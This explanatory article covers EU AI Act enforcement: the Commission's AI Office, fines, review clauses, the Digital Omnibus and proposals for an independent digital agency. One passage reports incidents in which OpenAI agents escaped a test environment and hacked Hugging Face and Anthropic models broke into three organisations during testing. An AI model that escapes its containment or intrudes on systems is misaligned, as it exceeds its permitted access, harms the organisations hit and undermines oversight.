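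4. **Fines.** Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a developer that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules, withholds information, refuses access to the model or ignores a requested measure. The maximum is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Article 94 protects the developer's procedural rights. The Commission must share its preliminary findings with the developer and hear the developer before it imposes a fine. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

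Some obligations, such as those on documentation and copyright, apply to all general-purpose models. Heavier ones, such as testing for and reducing systemic risks, apply only to models that the Act classes as posing such risks. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risks if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). The November draft set this figure ten times higher. Parliament's text also had a threshold, but crossing it would not have triggered the heavier obligations.

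National authorities still enforce the rules on most other AI systems. The main exception is for systems whose developer also made the underlying general-purpose model. Lawmakers changed the scope of this exception in 2026, as Digital Watch's *EU reaches provisional deal on targeted AI Act changes* reports.

### The Board, the scientific panel and the advisory forum

The Board in the final Act largely follows the Council's version, and one of the member states' representatives chairs it. Its members serve for three years, renewable once. The EDPS is an observer, and the Commission's AI Office attends without a vote and provides the secretariat. The Board advises both the Commission and the member states. The Commission must consult the Board before evaluating a model, but does not need its agreement.

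The Board also cannot settle disputes between national authorities, a power that the rapporteurs' first draft had given to Parliament's Office. Novelli and colleagues think this could be a serious weakness. Under the GDPR, the European Data Protection Board can issue binding decisions when national authorities disagree, and this has mattered in cases against large technology companies based in Ireland. Novelli and colleagues worry that authorities in countries where democracy is weakening might interpret the AI Act's limits on biometric surveillance loosely. The Commission could still take such a country to court for breaching EU law, but this is slow, and police may have already used the technology to identify protesters.

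The scientific panel is new. Its experts must be independent of AI companies and may not take instructions from anyone, which is close to what Parliament wanted for its Office's director. They advise the Office on general-purpose models and can send it a "qualified alert" about a dangerous one. But the Commission selects the experts and decides what to do about their alerts.

The advisory forum follows Parliament's text, except that it has to meet only twice a year instead of four times. Novelli and colleagues doubt that the Act needs both the panel and the forum, and describe the forum as essentially an institutionalised form of lobbying.

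### The review clauses

Article 112 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, keeps both reviews that Parliament wanted. By 2 August 2028, the Commission must evaluate whether the AI Office has enough powers and whether to "upgrade" it and increase its resources. By 2 August 2029, and every four years after that, the Commission must report on the Act as a whole. The report must cover the structure of enforcement and the possible need for an EU agency to fix any shortcomings, and the Commission must attach proposed amendments where appropriate.

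The assessment of whether an agency is needed is due earlier than Parliament had asked, five years after the law entered into force instead of about seven. But the Commission now has a larger stake in the outcome. Under Parliament's text, it would have assessed an Office separate from itself. In 2029, it must assess whether an agency should take over work that the Commission does itself.

The table compares the three designs.

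| | The Board, as proposed in 2021 | Parliament's Office, 2023 | Final law, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal personality | None specified | Yes | No, the AI Office is part of the Commission |
| Head | The Commission, as chair | An executive director, appointed by the management board | A Commission official in DG CNECT |
| Votes | National supervisory authorities and the EDPS | One for each of the 27 national supervisory authorities | The Commission decides on general-purpose models; member states vote on the Board, which advises |
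| Budget | None of its own | Its own | Part of the Commission's |
| Investigation | None; national authorities investigate | Coordinates joint investigations by national authorities | The Commission investigates general-purpose models; national authorities investigate most other AI systems |
| Fines | None; gives advice on fines | None; national authorities impose them | The Commission fines developers of general-purpose models; national authorities handle most other cases |

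## The Commission's AI Office at work, and the new calls for an agency

For its first two and a half years, the Commission's AI Office had to rely on developers' voluntary cooperation. The rules on general-purpose models applied from August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. In the months before then, OpenAI gave the Commission access to a new model, according to IAPP. Anthropic declined a meeting with MEPs and the EU's cybersecurity agency about the risks of its Mythos model, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. A Commission spokesman said that after August the Commission would make sure it got access to Mythos if necessary.

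### Staff and units

In 2024 the Commission announced that the Office would employ more than 140 people, and by 2026 it had roughly that many. The Commission's web page *European AI Office* gives the figure as more than 125. Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, told an MEP it was more than 140.

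Only a minority of the AI Office's staff examine the most powerful models. Virkkunen counted just over 40 people in the AI Safety unit, while *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gave a figure of 36 in late July. Three days later the Commission announced another 38 people to monitor AI companies, according to *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026). If all 38 work on models, the total comes to about half of the 160 supervisory staff that the think tank Pour Demain recommends by 2030. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) cites that recommendation and adds that the Commission's team for the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, had a larger staff and years of experience with competition cases.

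Judging by their names, two of the Office's six units, "Regulation and Compliance" and "AI Safety", deal mainly with the AI Act. The other four cover robotics, innovation policy, AI for social benefit, and health. The Office also works on the Commission's plans to get European companies to build and use more AI. Combining these roles has practical advantages, since people who fund AI research know the field. But officials responsible for the success of European AI also work beside those who decide how strictly to police its American competitors.

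### The first requests

The AI Office issued its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. More than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia received one, according to Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026).

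Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission asked the 30 or more companies about copyright, mostly because they had not published the required summary of their training data or had ignored informal questions. The Commission also asked some developers of the most advanced models about safety. It wanted to know how they would stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they gave to outside evaluators, and how they monitored a model's use after release. Virkkunen said some developers did not get a request because the Commission had already been in close contact with them.

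The letters were titled "Simple request for information". If a company does not answer, the Commission can send a second request, and a company that ignores that one risks a fine. The Office prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues" and keep its formal powers for cases these do not resolve, according to its guidance as summarised by WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's blog.

In May, Christoph had asked whether the Office would send out routine requests or wait for something to go wrong. The copyright questions look routine. The safety questions are harder to classify because they came after several security breaches. In July, OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 31 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three other organisations during testing. The Commission was in talks with both companies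 that day, according to Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

The Commission then sharpened its tone. On 11 September its spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not previously raised a recall in public over specific incidents.

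In October Virkkunen confirmed that the Office had sent requests for information about security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report, says that the requests concerned the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents and that the Office sent them because it found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. The topics match those of August, so these may be the same letters.

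Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) points out that the AI Act may not cover such incidents. The Act's duties fall on companies that place a model on the EU market, and a model that escapes during testing may not be on any market yet. If a court read the law that way, the Commission, or an independent agency applying the same law, would have strong powers over released models but weak ones over models still in testing, where both incidents began.

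Still, the Commission's AI Office could demand answers. The office Parliament proposed could have raised the incidents in its regular talks with developers, but it would have needed a national authority to compel a reply.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

While the Office was preparing for August, lawmakers were amending the AI Act. The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI in November 2025, and Parliament gave its final approval on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's press release. The Omnibus postponed some obligations and banned AI tools that create sexual images of people without their consent. In the recitals, printed in a Council of the EU note, lawmakers blame delays in technical standards and in member states' preparations for making compliance harder than expected.

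It also moved work from national authorities to the Commission. According to Christoph, who described the text shortly before its adoption, the Office becomes the sole supervisor of AI systems built on their developer's own model. The Office also takes over supervision of AI systems that are part of very large online platforms or search engines.

When a developer offers a chatbot built on its own model, the Office checks both the model and the chatbot, for example whether the chatbot tells people they are talking to a machine. If a bank builds a customer service assistant on the same model, the bank answers to a national authority for the assistant. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes this division for the rules on transparency and banned practices. This arrangement spares developers from dealing with 27 authorities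 over one product, but it gives a small Office a lot more to supervise.

Governments tried to restrain the Office during the negotiations. An early Council draft would have required it to open proceedings whenever it had reasonable grounds for suspicion. Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act frames and limits powers* reports that a later draft only allowed it to do so. Companies would not have had to answer a "simple request", but they could have been fined for distorting the data they provided. In return, the same draft strengthened the Office's inspections, giving it access to premises, documents, employees and data much as in competition cases.

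Agence Europe presents the change from a duty to an option as a limit on the Office. The change would also have given the Commission more freedom, but the Commission would then have had to defend its decision to open a case to an angry foreign government, because it could no longer say it had no choice.

### Pressure on the Commission

The best evidence that politics affects the Commission's enforcement comes from other laws. *Closing the EU Enforcement Gap* (Zenner and Koomen, 2026) says that the Commission delayed decisions against Apple and Meta under the Digital Markets Act (DMA) after US tariff threats in 2025. It also says that Commission President Ursula von der Leyen personally held back a fine on Google's search business in early 2026, after the competition department had prepared it. In *EU needs European digital agency to close enforcement gap, experts say*, Bertuzzi mentions media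 reports that Trade Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič lobbied to delay an antitrust penalty against Google because it might endanger a trade truce with the US.

In November 2025 the US government openly asked for concessions on digital rules in return for lower steel tariffs, and Commission Vice-President Teresa Ribera called this blackmail, according to Bruegel. A month later the US imposed visa restrictions on Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had overseen digital policy.

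But the Commission has resisted some of the pressure. It fined X €120 million under the DSA in December 2025. It later fined Google under the DMA and drew another tariff threat from President Trump, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). Bruegel, which wants to take some of these powers away from the Commission, conceded in March 2026 that there was "as yet no evidence" that the Commission had enforced the DMA, the DSA or the AI Act incorrectly. It added that improper inaction is hard to prove because outsiders rarely know enough to say that the Commission should have opened a case.

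None of these episodes concerns the AI Act. The Commission could not enforce the rules on models until August 2026, so before then it had no AI fines to delay. There is reason to expect similar pressure, because the Commission enforces the AI Act against some of the same American companies, including Google, while it negotiates with Washington on trade and security. This is a good reason to worry about the AI Act, but it is weaker evidence than a delayed decision would be.

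Pressure can also come from Europeans who want the Commission to be harsher on foreign companies. Bruegel searched Commission documents on digital policy and found that the phrase "protect European" appeared about four times a year from 2000 to 2019 and 48 times a year from 2020 to 2025. This is a crude measure, since the Commission also had much more digital policy to write about. But terms such as "systemic risk" in the AI Act are vague enough for a protectionist enforcer to exploit.

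### The argument for an agency

Bruegel's *It is time for an independent European Digital Authority* (September 2025) argues that the Commission cannot be both a political body and a credible watchdog. The treaties set it up as a technocratic institution, but it now pursues its own goals in trade, defence and technology. An agency could investigate companies and punish breaches of all three laws, while the Commission would still decide which companies the laws cover. The article admits that an agency might be less accountable and have less influence on new laws, but argues that the political pressure is serious enough to outweigh these drawbacks.

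Some governments were interested too. Bruegel writes that ministers from 13 EU countries discussed a single digital regulator in October 2025, but the news report it cites predates the meeting and shows only that the idea was on the agenda.

Bruegel's argument about foreign threats depends on the idea that giving up a choice can help. In March 2026 it set this out as a game in which the EU chooses whether to enforce its rules and the US chooses whether to impose a tariff. Enforcement benefits the EU and harms the US by a smaller amount. A trade war hurts both, and the EU loses more from it than it gains from enforcement. The numbers below are made up to fit these assumptions, with the EU's result first.

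| | US imposes a tariff | US imposes no tariff |
|---|---|---|
| EU enforces | −3, −4 | 2, −1 |
| EU does not enforce | −5, −3 | 0, 0 |

Normally the EU enforces and the US does nothing, because each does better that way whatever the other chooses. But if the US can convince the EU that it will answer any enforcement with a tariff, the EU gets −3 if it enforces and 0 if it doesn't, so it gives in. If an agency enforces the law and the Commission cannot stop it, the bottom row, where the EU doesn't enforce, disappears. The US then gains nothing by threatening a tariff, and imposing one would only move it from −1 to −4.

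The US might still retaliate, as Bruegel accepts. In January 2026 the State Department threatened the United Kingdom over an investigation of X by Ofcom, the British communications regulator, although the British government does not control Ofcom's investigations. If the US carried out such a threat against the EU, the EU would be stuck at −3 and could no longer retreat to 0. The US could also aim its threats at lawmakers, whom an agency cannot protect. They can amend the AI Act, and the Omnibus showed that this is not hard to do.

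### Does independence improve enforcement?

The research Bruegel cites moderately supports independence. Koop and Hanretty (2018) compared competition authorities in 30 OECD countries and found that those with more formal independence ranked higher for the perceived quality of their work. Larger authorities also ranked higher, which is relevant to the AI Office, where a few dozen people examine models.

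Ma (2010) found that formal independence alone brings no improvement, and Guidi (2015) confirmed this. These results are in some tension with those of Koop and Hanretty, who found a benefit from formal independence, possibly because they measured reputation. Observers may think better of an authority because its statute makes it look independent. The studies of utility and financial regulators reviewed by Koop and Jordana (2022) found either an improvement or no significant effect.

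Bruegel also cites Lambert (2019), which found that US regulators were 44.7 percent less likely to take action against banks that lobbied them. This shows a risk of political influence, but it is poor evidence that an independent agency would prevent it, because several US bank regulators, including the Federal Reserve, are formally independent.

None of these studies looked at an AI regulator, and comparisons between countries can't easily separate the effect of independence from everything else that makes an authority good. Still, the studies suggest that legal personality alone would have done little for the Office Parliament proposed.

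### Turning a health agency into an enforcer

Kai Zenner and Maria Koomen have proposed the most detailed plan for a new body, in three steps. Zenner runs the office of the German MEP Axel Voss but writes in a personal capacity. Koomen is an independent analyst.

1. **A forum, from 2027.** The EU's digital regulators would share information and write joint guidance, with the European Data Protection Supervisor as secretariat. The Commission would chair the forum without a vote. The forum would have no binding powers.
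2. **A Digital Enforcement Agency, in the 2028–2034 EU budget period.** The EU would convert the European Health and Digital Executive Agency (HaDEA), which manages EU funding programmes from Brussels. The new agency would enforce the AI Act, the DMA and the DSA, and step in on data protection and data sharing where national enforcement had failed.
3. **Treaty reform, with no date.** This would allow fully independent agencies for the whole digital market. All member states would have to agree and ratify.

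In the second step, the Commission would keep the power to decide which general-purpose models pose systemic risks. The agency would investigate and impose fines, and an executive board modelled on AMLA's would make the final decisions. The Council would appoint the chair from a Commission shortlist after Parliament's approval, for a five-year term, renewable once. Sitting politicians and senior Commission officials could not apply. Fees from the supervised companies would add to the agency's budget.

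Zenner and Koomen estimate that the agency would need 450 to 500 people, or about ten for each company in each field of supervision. About 140 would work on general-purpose models and data processing. About 350 of the total would come from the Commission's existing and planned enforcement teams.

Zenner and Koomen chose HaDEA because it already has offices, payroll and accounts, and because few people would fight to keep it as it is. They hope that governments will object less to converting an agency than to creating one. In their summary, they promise "no standalone legislative proposal", but their plan calls for a founding act and amendments to each of the digital laws, since executive agencies are not allowed to enforce the law against private companies. HaDEA's staff manage grants, so people who know how to examine an AI model would have to come from elsewhere. The result would essentially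 be a new agency, although using HaDEA's existing administration would probably save some time.

### Why Bruegel would leave the AI Act with the Commission for now

By March 2026 Bruegel economist Mario Mariniello, who had argued for a digital authority the previous September, recommended an agency for the DSA but not yet for the AI Act or the DMA. The DSA faces the most political pressure, because it touches on free speech, and its obligations are unlikely to change soon. The DMA overlaps too much with the Commission's work on competition.

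The Meroni doctrine's limits on delegation were not the main obstacle for the AI Act. Bruegel sorts enforcement powers by how much political judgment they involve. Requesting information, testing, inspecting and finding breaches are mostly technical, and so are fines if the law sets clear criteria for them. Deciding which companies the rules cover and judging whether a company has done enough about a systemic risk involve more discretion. Bruegel thinks the AI Act carries less legal risk than the DMA because most of it resembles product safety law.

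That fits the duty to document a model better than the duty to reduce the risk of losing control of it. No settled test shows whether a developer has done enough to keep an AI agent from escaping, and Bruegel concedes in a footnote that such obligations may leave some discretion. Under Zenner and Koomen's division of labour, the Commission would choose the models but the agency would judge the safeguards, so this difficulty would remain.

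Bruegel objected to the timing. Lawmakers had added the rules for general-purpose models in a hurry, and the Commission then proposed to amend the Act before all of it applied. Because the law was changing so often, Bruegel wanted AI experts to stay in the Commission, which drafts the EU's legislative proposals. It left open the possibility of an agency for the AI Act once the rules are stable.

Zenner and Koomen reply that the relevant parts of the Act will have been in force for two years by 2028. This only partly answers the objection, because lawmakers could still change the rules again, and AI may change faster than the rules do. On expertise, they would keep policy and designation staff in the Commission and have the agency publish regular assessments of new risks. They also doubt that sharing a building helps as much as Commission officials say, because the AI Office and the teams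 for the DMA and DSA have struggled to coordinate on deepfakes.

Bruegel's own brief also notes that the EU's financial agencies have had substantial influence over technical standards, so an agency outside the Commission can evidently still help write detailed rules. The more immediate drawback is that moving a team of this size to a new employer could slow its first big cases. Bruegel expects even a DSA agency to take three to four years to set up. If lawmakers passed a founding act in 2028, a Digital Enforcement Agency on the same timetable would be ready in 2031 or 2032.

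Waiting also has a drawback, because the EU negotiates its long-term budget only once every seven years. Zenner and Koomen want a plan for the agency in the budget talks before the Commission's reviews of 2028 and 2029. They expect opposition from national authorities, some technology companies, governments that want to limit EU spending, and the Commission itself, which would have to propose the founding act and would lose powers and money if it passed.
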